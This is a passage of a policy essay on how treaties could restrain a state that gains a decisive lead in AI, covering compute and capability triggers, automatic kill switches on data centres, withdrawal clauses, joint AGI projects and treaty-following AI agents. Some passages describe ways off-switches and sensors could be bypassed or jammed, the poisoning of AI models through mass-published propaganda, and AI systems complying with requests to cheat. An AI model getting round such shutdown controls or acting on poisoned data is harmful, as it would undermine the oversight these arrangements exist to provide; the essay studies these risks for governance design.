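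These clauses worked without an enforcer because they only released the injured parties from their own promises. That release penalizes the offender when the injured parties can build as fast as it can, and the United States could build much faster than Japan. Against a country with a large lead in AI, the penalty would be as weak as the retaliation that reporting rules rely on.

### What could set off an AI trigger

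Compute is the easiest trigger to define. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require a new international agency to review those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Its penalties would not be automatic, because an Executive Council of 15 states would first have to find a violation. The Council could then make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. It would decide by majority with no vetoes, so if every member voted, a leading state on the Council would need seven other members on its side to avoid a penalty.

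The draft also has a default that favours the builder. If the agency doesn't respond to a proposed run within 30 days, the run counts as approved, although the agency can extend the deadline. A follower would prefer the opposite default, under which a run would be blocked if an overloaded or deadlocked agency didn't respond. But that default would give the follower a reason to keep the agency deadlocked.

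Better algorithms weaken a compute trigger just as they weaken a cap built into chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets the same limit of 10²⁴, puts the training of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. At the threefold yearly gain used earlier, in about 18 months a permitted run would match that model. Under the tentative draft, the director-general could lower the limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

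A test of ability comes closer to what a follower fears, but the test may stop working as AI improves. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that an AI system completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it could give only a lower bound of 16 hours. If a treaty had set a trigger at 40 hours, a working week, METR's tasks could not have reliably distinguished a system at 20 hours from one at 200, so nobody could have shown that the trigger should fire. Longer tasks would extend the scale, but timing people on some of them would take weeks.

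The parties would therefore need a rule for results above the range the tests can measure. Counting them as a breach would set off the trigger as soon as a system passed the top of the scale, even if it were harmless, while not counting them would let a developer keep advancing the system beyond that point without setting off the trigger.

An unsafe system can also pass a safety test. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an AI system that paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make produce harmful answers. None succeeded in all ten test cases, but several people did within five days of the developers opening the challenge to the public.

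The third possible trigger is an incident. A treaty could, for example, tighten its limits after any AI-caused disaster above a certain cost. Finke considers the opposite use, in which a period without incidents would help to justify looser limits, and finds that anyone willing to cause an incident could manipulate it. It can also be unclear whether the AI system, its user or its manufacturer is to blame. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A leader could therefore be punished for a crime that someone else committed with its software. An incident trigger also takes effect only after the harm, which is too late if the incident is the leader's attack on the follower.

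### Automatic degradation

Patell and Guest suggest automating the penalty. Under automatic degradation, a mechanism would lock or gradually disable some of the leader's most important assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, if there were credible evidence that the leader had launched a first strike. A first strike here means an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Their toy example is a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centres. The assets work like a deposit that the leader forfeits without anyone having to decide to enforce the penalty.

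False alarms are the obvious danger. Suppose a sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of wrongly reporting a strike. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 31 percent. Requiring two independent sensors to report a strike on the same day reduces that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. But if each sensor would detect a real strike 95 percent of the time, both would detect it only about 90 percent of the time.

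A way to stop the penalty process would limit the damage from an error. Patell and Guest compare this with the Security Council's power to halt snapback, and are unsure whether an AI version of snapback should include a similar power. A leader with a decisive advantage might use it to escape the penalty, but without it a false alarm could be disastrous. Gradual penalties would partly solve this problem. If the leader's data centres lost 5 percent of their capacity a day, an error corrected after two days would have removed 10 percent. But a leader that could win a war in one day would lose only 5 percent before winning.

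The follower could also fake evidence of a strike to shut down the leader's data centres before attacking, while the leader would want to hide a real strike. Patell and Guest think blocking a signal may often be easier than forging an authenticated one, since jamming can be enough. The reverse may be true of sensors that pick up radar or ground tremors, because faking an event could be easier than concealing every trace of a real one.

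A treaty could require data centres to shut down whenever they stop receiving an "all clear" signal. The leader would then gain nothing by jamming the sensors, but the follower could shut down the leader's data centres by cutting a cable. Without this rule, the leader could cut the cable itself to avoid a shutdown. Chip licences that lapse work in a similar way to the "all clear" signal.

A switch on the leader's soil has another weakness. A leader planning a first strike could send electricians to bypass it the night before, or install its own generators behind it. Inspectors might notice if they were still there, but they can lose access quickly once a war begins, as they did in Iran. A switch abroad is safer, but the asset must then depend on something abroad, such as a foreign power supply. Patell and Guest point out that a non-automatic version of the switch may already exist because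 of hackers like Volt Typhoon, which the US government links to China and has found inside American infrastructure. No treaty governs that access, and the United States is trying to remove it.

The leader could also train new AI systems that the switch doesn't cover. Patell and Guest consider the cost of building them some deterrent. They suggest that the trigger might also cover the attempt, so that anyone caught building such systems would lose the use of their existing ones. That would help as long as the leader needed the existing systems and the other parties could find the new ones.

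The three kinds of automatic consequence have different weak points under the five tests.

| Test | Sanctions that return | Release of the others from their limits | Automatic degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the thing? | Other states control their own markets and banks | Each follower controls its own building programme | The leader, unless the switch is abroad |
| Does it keep its value to the leader? | Less and less as the leader needs less trade | Only while the followers might catch up | Yes, until it has better assets elsewhere |
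| How long would substitution take? | As long as it takes to replace suppliers and customers | No time, since the leader loses nothing it has | As long as it takes to build systems without the switch |
| Who must act, and could the leader stop them? | Many governments, any of which may refuse | The followers, unless the leader threatens them | Nobody, unless the leader disables the switch or hides the signal |
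| Would others see a breach in time? | Only while inspectors have access | The same, though a refusal to answer can count as a breach | Only if the sensors work before the attack succeeds |

### Leaving by the legal route

A state that pulls far ahead may not need to break the treaty if it can withdraw. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The convention also lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties didn't foresee the change and it meets further conditions. The leading state might claim that its lead was such a change. The parties could weaken that claim by stating in the treaty that they expected one of them to pull far ahead.

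Most arms control treaties have a withdrawal clause. It typically lets a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", so the state that wants to leave also decides whether the condition is met. The United States used such a clause to leave the ABM Treaty, giving notice in December 2001 and withdrawing six months later. It put its first long-range interceptor into a silo in Alaska in July 2004. Russia therefore had more than two and a half years' warning, but only six months of that came from the notice period, and the rest came from the time it took to build the system.

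Notice can also be much shorter in practice than on paper. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice (Finke gives six). North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. When it resumed its withdrawal in January 2003, it claimed it had only one day left to wait. The United States and many others still don't accept that it left lawfully, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Russia avoided the question in 2023 by announcing that it was suspending its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, instead of withdrawing.

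Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an agreement between the NATO countries and China that caps the size of training runs. The notice period is meant for a case in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice at once could resume larger runs before the outsider caught up. In a study Finke cites, only about 28 percent of the 86 international agreements had shorter notice periods. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

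This is a good reason to keep the notice short when the threat is an outsider, but a follower worried about another signatory needs it to be long. Four months would do little to slow a leader that already had the chips. Suppose it used a million chips like Nvidia's H100 to serve customers, which a cap on training runs would allow. At half their rated speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ calculations in 34 minutes and one a thousand times larger in 23 days. The leader could plan the larger run during the notice period and start it the day the treaty stopped binding it.

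After the leader gives notice that it is leaving the treaty, the follower's time to prepare is the notice period plus the time the leader then needs to get out of reach. Suppose the follower needs 18 months to find new suppliers and strengthen its defences. If the leader would need two years after leaving, four months' notice is plenty. If AI research cut the leader's time to three months, the same notice would give the follower only seven months, and the notice period would have to be longer than 15 months. A leader that had pulled far ahead through research the treaty allowed could be out of reach before it gave notice, and no notice period would be long enough.

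The tentative draft treaty makes leaving much harder by requiring 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. A leader that complied would have to rebuild its computing capacity before it could benefit from leaving. A leader that refused would be in breach while the others still had up to a year to respond, though in stage three it would have little to fear from them.

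The notice could also be a trigger. The leader would be declaring its own exit, so nobody would have to detect it or dispute it. From that day, the followers could be free of their own limits, foreign suppliers could stop deliveries, and hosts could lock the chips they held, while the leader stayed bound until the notice period ended. But if the penalty for giving notice were as large as the penalty for cheating, a leader might cheat in secret and never give notice. Finke similarly warns that a treaty that leaves states too little sovereignty makes violations more likely. The penalty for leaving openly should therefore be smaller than that for a hidden breach.

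A long notice period also gives a government time to reconsider, or voters time to replace it. In November 2019 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. It left a year later, rejoined within four months under a new president, and gave notice again in 2025 after another change of president. If the notice period were longer than a president's term, an administration could complete the exit only if it won re-election. A government that wanted the option of leaving quickly would be unlikely to sign such a clause.

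The same problem arises when a treaty has an end date. Finke proposes that the AI agreement end after five years, by which time a new organisation should have proposed conditions for loosening the limits. If the parties can't agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A leader that was well ahead by then could get out by refusing to extend. The parties could reverse the default, as Resolution 2231 did, so that the treaty continued unless they agreed to end it. A leader that wanted to leave would then have to give notice or break the treaty openly, and either could trigger whatever penalties the others still controlled.

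## Joint international projects

A notice period for withdrawal does little to hold a leader that can go back to its own data centres and researchers. In a joint project, the parties merge their work on the most advanced AI in one organisation and stop building such systems separately. None of them then gains a lead over the others, so none has to promise not to exploit one. Kronman calls this arrangement union and lists it among the ways to secure an agreement that no court can enforce. The members still have to agree on who controls the project, and whatever it becomes will also affect everyone outside it.

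Two weaker arrangements are often called joint projects too. In research cooperation, such as CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, states pay for shared equipment but keep their own laboratories. In a club led by one state, the others contribute money or parts and get some access, while the leading state makes the decisions and keeps the machines. Any member of a research cooperation could leave at any time and still have a working programme at the frontier of AI, but in a club only the leading state could. No state could do so in a joint project, because the staff, chips and models would all belong to the project.

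### Who would decide

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. Signatory governments would ban all other training runs above a set size (10²⁴ calculations in the proposal), and cloud-computing companies would enforce the ban. The laboratory would start with systems about as capable as the best of 2023, redesign them until it could prove them safe, and only then build stronger ones. If it couldn't, it would pause. Every member would share in the results, starting with scientific and medical discoveries. *Taking control* (2023), a companion policy paper, argues that the cap on everyone else would let the laboratory do this work without a race.

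The MAGIC proposal has no voting rule. Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries to join the ban but only a few to take part in the most sensitive research, so most members would depend on a laboratory that their own scientists might never enter.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* openly proposes a club, in which the United States, its allies and the big AI companies would pay for huge computing clusters on American soil, guarded by American agencies. Washington would consult its allies and then decide, and an ally that objected could complain or leave. The plan follows the F-35 fighter programme, in which an ally's contribution affects how much technology it receives and how soon. Members could send questions to the finished AI model over the internet, or a licensed company or agency in each country could hold a copy under inspection. The plan excludes China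 because the paper considers a joint project with it neither feasible nor desirable, given the risk of espionage.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, has the most detailed rules, although it calls the specifics "almost certainly off-base". The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders would share 15 percent. Countries that respected the limits on training would get 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale to other countries and to companies. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Forethought defends this by arguing that other countries can get most of the benefit by having a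 real say in only a few decisions.

Those few include deploying a model and releasing its weights. They would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The same rule covers enforcement of the treaty, which is a serious weakness because the other shareholders together have only 48 percent and could never vote to punish the United States. The two-thirds vote might not restrain the United States either. Companies' shares carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent. Unless the treaty required two-thirds of all shares, not just voting shares, only the need for six founders to agree would still restrain it.

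Aarne and Petrie are more concerned with what happens outside the project. There would have to be proof, through the reporting rules described earlier, that nobody was using chips elsewhere for frontier training. They call a shared project "a significant political ask", but think something close to one could grow out of agreements to share models or to give each bloc a veto.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would begin with a halt instead, under a council whose first members are the United States and China. According to Finke, a globally monitored development project is one of the conditions for ending that halt. The plans with the clearest rules on control therefore don't have China as a founder. MAGIC, which its proposers hope the United States and China would champion together,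 leaves control undecided.

### Who gives up what first

The United States proposed a joint project for nuclear technology in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal drew up the plan that March. An international authority would own the uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material, and countries would be licensed to do only safer work. On 14 June Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations, in which no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violating the agreement. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system of control was working.

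Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months, and would work out the controls separately. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949.

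Either order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, about nine in mid-1946. If Washington had then changed its mind, it would have known where the Soviet plants were. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could tell whether the Soviet Union was building any. It would still have had the people who knew how to make more, so Moscow had reason to doubt even a completed disarmament. The order may not have been decisive, since Stalin's bomb programme was already under way and he might have refused any version.

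A joint American-Chinese AI project would face the same quarrel over who shares first. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States handed over the weights of its best models first, China would close that gap even if the project then collapsed. If China opened its data centres first, the United States would learn what they could do and where to strike them.

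The allied plan could be adapted to avoid part of this problem. Its project would order the next generation of AI chips before anyone had them, build a pilot cluster, and build a larger one only if the pilot worked. Two rivals could do the same, pooling only what they expected to acquire and keeping their existing models and chips. The project would overtake both national efforts after a generation or two of chips, provided that it received all the new ones, from Chinese factories as well as from TSMC. The plan would fail if one side's existing models could already improve themselves on its existing chips, since that side would not need the next generation.

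### If the host takes the site

The country that hosts a joint project could send police into its laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues propose putting the laboratory in a neutral country and suggest Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Singapore has little interest in world dominance, but it could do little to stop a great power from taking the site. Singapore might also struggle to supply enough electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that the largest training run feasible by 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts, and Singapore's power stations produce about 6.5 gigawatts on average.

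The Acheson–Lilienthal committee instead wanted the international authority to spread its plants among countries, so that a state that seized the plants on its soil would know that other countries had them too. Forethought's plan applies the same logic, placing half of the project's computing power in the United States and half on the territory of other founders.

An even split of chips between two rivals is safer than a split between one large country and eight smaller ones. Suppose the project has 10 million chips, with half in the United States and the rest spread evenly among the other eight founders. If the United States seized the chips on its soil, each of the others would have only 625,000, and the eight would have to agree on a response while the United States acted alone. The United States would also have whatever chips American companies were using outside the project.

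Spreading the chips also slows the work. The allied paper, which prefers a single cluster for this reason, cites an experiment in which training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. If the penalty were about the same for a large model, a project would only keep pace with an outside rival that had half as many chips. Spreading the chips is therefore a practical safeguard only if the project has no serious competitor, so its security depends on the ban on outside training.

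Forethought adds off-switches that the leaders of all the founding members could use, and would split the key to the weights so that unlocking them took the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If any of the nine leaders could stop the data centres alone, and each had a 1 percent chance a year of doing so by mistake or in a quarrel, the chance of at least one stoppage in ten years would be about 60 percent. Requiring several leaders to act together would make stoppages much rarer, but the host could then keep the data centres running by persuading or frightening fewer leaders.

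Like chips held abroad, these measures matter most once the host no longer needs foreign suppliers but still fears an attack, provided its engineers can't disable the switches before the other founders notice. The allied plan offers no protection at any stage, because the United States would hold the clusters from the start and would only have to stop consulting its partners.

### Why Washington gave up votes in Intelsat

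Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, is the best test of whether voting rules can restrain the largest funder. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the American share fell. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in 1964. Votes followed each country's use of the system, which the parties estimated from telephone traffic, and the United States began with 60.1 percent. New members could take no more than 17 percent of the votes in total, and Forethought says that this kept the American share above 50.5 percent. (The starting share must have been nearer 61 percent for that to be true, because 60.1 percent diluted by 17 percent is 49.9.)

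Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent of the votes in addition to the American share, and so at least some European support. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the additional requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members couldn't agree within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but couldn't block it permanently. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

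The United States also ran the system through COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose. Negotiations for a permanent agreement opened in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much of the system the United States used, and gave COMSAT until 1979 to hand over management. They made it easier for groups of countries to set up their own regional satellites.

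Washington kept its 1964 promise to renegotiate, although it had tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. It had wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in poorer countries, and imposing a system would have undermined both. It also needed other governments to allow ground stations and to allocate radio frequencies through a body where each country had one vote. Above all, everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Washington gave up later influence, which it expected to lose anyway, in exchange for control of the early choices, such as which type of satellite to build.

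Intelsat therefore shows that a project can survive a power shift that weakens its leader. AI might instead strengthen the leader, and Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance is going to grow. Forethought's draft treaty still borrows the device, calling for permanent arrangements within five years of the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. By then the United States might no longer need anything from the other countries.

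A better clause would schedule the reduction in the original text, for example by cutting the American share from 52 to 40 percent on a fixed date with no further talks. Even that would help only with matters the United States couldn't settle by force, such as the use of data centres in Japan or Germany.

For now the other members have more to bargain with than they had in 1964. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it can't yet make the most advanced AI chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Forethought lists threats that allies could make, including withholding those machines and banning their citizens from working on American projects. It acknowledges that many of these seem unlikely today, but expects governments to become bolder if they believe powerful AI is close. The allies would have to settle the voting rules while such threats still worked.

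The leader's control also gave the others a reason to leave. In the early 1970s, the United States would launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites only if they carried no commercial traffic. European governments then paid for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

### Members who leave with what they know

People who work on a joint project learn how to repeat the work elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the laboratory's scientists sign secrecy agreements, with prison for anyone who broke them, and promise not to work on similar projects after they left. The laboratory would also divide the work so that each person saw only a small part of it.

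These rules can restrain an individual who wants a better salary, but they are much weaker against a government, because a country that had left the project would be unlikely to enforce the contracts by jailing its own engineers for coming home. Dividing the work into compartments doesn't help much either. Suppose there are ten compartments and a member country has 20 engineers, each assigned to one at random. The chance that the member has nobody in a given compartment is about 12 percent, so on average its engineers would together have seen almost nine of the ten.

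Britain's experience with the Manhattan Project shows that a leading country can shut out its partner, but the partner can keep the knowledge it gained. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent, and British scientists joined the American project. In August 1946 Congress passed a law that cut off nearly all cooperation, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent. But several of the scientists had come home knowing how to build a bomb. In January 1947 the British government decided to build one, and it tested the bomb in October 1952.

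For a follower, then, staff inside the project are insurance that nobody can take back, though the leader will see them as a leak. With enough chips, AI researchers could repeat their work much faster than the British did. Some of what they learned might be especially dangerous outside the project. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the laboratory to look for ways to get the same ability from smaller models, and warn that anyone who applied these methods to the largest models could make them far more powerful.

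Controlling chips slows a departing member more than any promise from its staff. Under the MAGIC plan, members would refuse to sell chips, chip designs or chip-making equipment to a signatory that broke the rules. A country that relied on imports might need years to build a rival programme, while one with its own chip factories might need months. The embargo would barely slow a leader in the last stage of development, so the member the others most need to keep could also leave most easily.

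### Parts that need each other

Russia's relations with two international projects after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine show what keeps members together. Fifteen governments signed the agreement for the International Space Station in January 1998. American companies and Russia's space industry built parts that can't easily operate without each other. The American solar panels supply most of the electricity, including some for the Russian side. Russian engines and cargo ships have provided most of the boosts that counter the station's gradual loss of height. Russian thrusters also take over when the American gyroscopes that control the station's orientation reach their limit.

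The rules of the International Space Station partnership favour the United States. NASA has the right to 76.6 percent of the research use of the station outside the Russian segment, and Japan, Europe and Canada share the rest. Russia keeps the use of its own modules. But from July 2011, when the space shuttle retired, until May 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian rockets, at prices of up to about $90 million a seat. The partnership survived Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia said in July 2022 that it would leave after 2024, then agreed the following year to stay until 2028.

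The United States has meanwhile been reducing its dependence on Russia. An American cargo ship raised the station's orbit in June 2022, and a SpaceX capsule did so in November 2024. Before the first Russian engine module arrived in July 2000, two years late, NASA had already paid for a replacement in case it never came. The partners' dependence has lasted more than two decades because substitutes for large pieces of space hardware are slow and expensive to build.

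CERN broke with Russia without much difficulty. Twelve European states founded the laboratory in 1954, and Russia was never a member, only an observer with a cooperation agreement that needed renewing every five years. In 2022 CERN's member states suspended Russia's observer status and announced that they wouldn't renew the agreement. When it expired on 30 November 2024, about 500 scientists linked to Russian institutions lost access unless they had found a post elsewhere. CERN also lost a contribution of about 40 million Swiss francs to the upgrade of its main accelerator. Russian institutes had built parts of the accelerator and its detectors, but these were already in place, and CERN didn't need Russia's permission to keep using them. CERN kept its separate agreement with an international institute in Dubna, near Moscow.

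ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, kept Russia as a member. Each member makes some of the components itself, and a giant Russian magnet left St Petersburg for the site in November 2022. Without Russia, the other members would have had to make such parts themselves, which would have delayed the project by years. Once all the parts are installed, ITER will depend on Russia much less, as CERN did.

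| Test | Members tied only by rules, as at CERN | Members tied by machinery, as on the Space Station |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the thing? | Whoever controls the site | Each member controls a part that the whole needs |
| Does it keep its value to the leader? | Only while the leader gains more inside than it could alone | Yes, while the whole stops without the missing part |
| How long would substitution take? | As long as the leader needs to set up its own programme | As long as the leader needs to copy the missing part |
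| Who must act, and could the leader stop them? | The other members, by votes that the leader may block | Any member, by withholding its part, unless the leader seizes it |
| Would others see a breach in time? | If their staff work inside and inspectors can track outside chips | The same, and a member that stops supplying its part is obvious at once |

An AI project could copy the Space Station by splitting the model itself. The first half of its calculations would run in the United States and the second half in China, so neither country could use the model if the other switched off its half. The split would limit the model's speed, because data would have to travel there and back for each fragment of a word. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel 11,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so the model could produce at most about nine fragments a second in any one conversation, though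 it could hold many conversations at once.

This dependence wouldn't last as long as the Space Station's. The leader could record what the foreign half sent back and train a replacement to imitate it, perhaps within months, or train a whole new model. Each side could also learn something about the other's questions from the traffic, so neither would use the shared model for its secrets. The parts of an AI project that take years to replace are chip factories and the machines inside them, so a lasting dependence would need the divided supply chain suggested earlier for chips held abroad.

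### A project stronger than its members

Finke points out that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single signatory. He thinks this makes it an unusual goal for a government, and so one that may never be reached. At first, the project would lack the territory and army that help make a state dangerous. Its data centres would also run on members' electricity, so members could restrain it in the first two stages by cutting off its electricity or its budget. They would lose this leverage if the project's AI designed weapons or ran their armed forces and power grids, since switching it off would then hurt them too. A small group of managers, or one government with friends among them, might control the project long before that.

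Countries outside a joint project may simply face a stronger leader. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that an American project with allies would frighten a rival less than a purely American one, because Washington would struggle to secretly persuade its partners to launch a surprise attack. The allies would also have to tell one another when large training runs began, and could pass some of that information to the rival. By contrast, *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that other countries can restrain a single leading state by threatening war or withholding parts for chip-making, while a consortium that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to threaten and would face fewer opponents.

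Both arguments can be right, and the follower has to weigh them. Suppose it sees an 80 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States alone would then get one, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would abuse it. The total risk is 24 percent, above the 20 percent threshold in the earlier example, so the follower would attack. A consortium might have a 90 percent chance of getting the advantage. If the allies cut the chance of abuse to 25 percent, the total risk falls to 18 percent and the follower waits. If they cut it only to 35 percent, the total is about 25 percent, slightly higher than with the United States alone. In the allied plan, Washington guards the clusters and makes the decisions, so a rival has little reason to think that the allies could stop Washington from abusing the advantage.

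Forethought's plan offers outsiders more, including a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. China could also join later by buying shares. But it would again be in the follower's position. As a latecomer, it would not be among the founders who must agree to major decisions, and the promise would come from a coalition whose members expect to be far ahead of everyone else.

The proposed remedies weaken as the strongest member, or the project itself, comes to need less from the others.

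| Danger | Proposed remedy | While it needs supplies and markets | While it needs only not to be attacked | When it needs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host seizes the site | Neutral host, sites in several countries, off-switches | Works, with help from suppliers | Works if the host can't disable the switches | Fails |
| A member leaves with trained staff | Secrecy contracts, compartments, chip embargo | The embargo works, the contracts hardly matter | Delays it by months | Fails |
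| The largest funder controls the votes | Larger majorities, a share that falls over time | Works while others can withhold something | Protects only what lies outside its territory | Fails |
| The project outgrows its members | Members keep control of its sites, power and money | Works | Works while they can manage without it | Fails |

Finke notes another way a member could gain power over the others. If a treaty lifted its limits on AI only after a joint project existed, and a particular country had to belong to it, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing to join. A follower that feared the leader might welcome this veto, and a leader could use it to preserve its existing lead.

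## AI systems built to obey the treaty

A project split among several countries restrains its strongest member only while that member depends on the others' territory, parts or power stations. Another proposal is to build the leader's AI systems to refuse to help it dominate the other countries. If the leader could not dominate them without those systems, nobody would have to punish it. This would be a foreclosure guarantee, and one of the few that could still bind a leader in stage three.

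### What a treaty-following agent would check

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself once someone has given it a goal. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose agents that do what their government tells them, except where that would breach one designated treaty. They sketch how a present-day reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, might do this:

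1. Before it accepts a goal or takes a step towards one, the agent looks for treaty provisions that might forbid it.
2. It works out the plausible readings of each provision.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law, or the rulings of a body that the treaty names, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares this with a level of legal risk that the parties have agreed to accept.
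5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and looks for a lawful alternative.

Suppose a treaty requires approval for any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, and an official asks an AI agent to schedule three runs of half that size and merge the resulting models. Each run is below the limit, but together they exceed it. The agent might put the chance of a breach at 80 percent, refuse because the parties had agreed on a maximum risk of 10 percent, and offer to apply for approval instead. A full legal analysis of every action would take too much computing, so the agent would also need a quick way to judge which actions need one.

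One argument for treaty-following agents is that ordinary AI agents would make treaties easier to break. Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some people refuse or talk to the press. An agent loyal only to its government would not be restrained by conscience, concern for its career or fear of a foreign court. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. They also see a use for treaty-following agents in benefit-sharing, because agents that ran the leading state's payments could make its pledge nearly irrevocable.

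### Who decides what the treaty means

By default, the agent would apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, which call for reading a treaty's words in good faith, according to their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter must also consider how the parties have applied the treaty since signing, which gives a government a reason to plant false records of that practice online. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite 2025 studies of the Pravda network, a group of websites and accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. The parties could protect their agents by letting them consult only an authenticated archive.

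Alternatively, the treaty could set up a tribunal whose rulings every agent must follow. The tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases before real ones arose. Unless the treaty named the first judges, the leader could block appointments and leave the tribunal as paralysed as the Iran sanctions committee.

Without a tribunal's ruling, two governments' AI agents might read the same treaty sentence differently. Government lawyers already tend to choose whichever defensible reading suits their employer, and Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored their interests altogether. Small differences would do little harm, but a disagreement over whether a new cyberweapon threatened another state's independence could start the crisis that the treaty was meant to prevent.

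An agent might even conclude that the treaty doesn't apply to it, because treaties bind states. The drafters could address this by listing the covered agents and making each state responsible for what its agents do. Withdrawal is a harder problem, which Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open. An agent that obeyed a treaty would also obey its withdrawal clause, so it could help the leader dominate the other states as soon as the notice period ended. A promise meant to last into stage three would have to rule out withdrawal, and few governments would agree to that.

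### Obeying a treaty and obeying domestic law

Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal adapts an idea from *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that agents should refuse actions that would break a broad range of a country's laws. The agents would be given a strong general motivation to obey the law, rather than having each law programmed in. They would have legal duties without being legal persons, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes as the plan's central innovation. Maas and Olasunkanmi ask for less, since their agent has no duties of its own and the treaty is simply a limit that its developers build into it.

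Law-following AI is mainly meant to protect a country's own people. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before a government gives AI agents any of its power, it should verify that they will obey the law even when told not to. That would protect a weaker treaty partner only against orders that break the stronger country's own law. An American military agent might refuse to join a war that Congress had not approved, but it would have no reason to refuse one that Congress had approved. American courts also apply a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty that conflicts with it, so a law-following agent could help to break the treaty once Congress had passed such an act. A treaty-following agent would still refuse, because one party can't change the text alone. A legislature might therefore object to an agent that put a foreign commitment above its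 own statutes.

Both ideas are at an early stage. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step", and LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that more than forty scholars were still discussing the research agenda.

### Respect for sovereignty in model specifications

Patell and Guest suggest a weaker version that uses model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave and that AI developers train their models to follow. In the UN Charter and the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China, the United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, so its developers could add that principle to their specifications.

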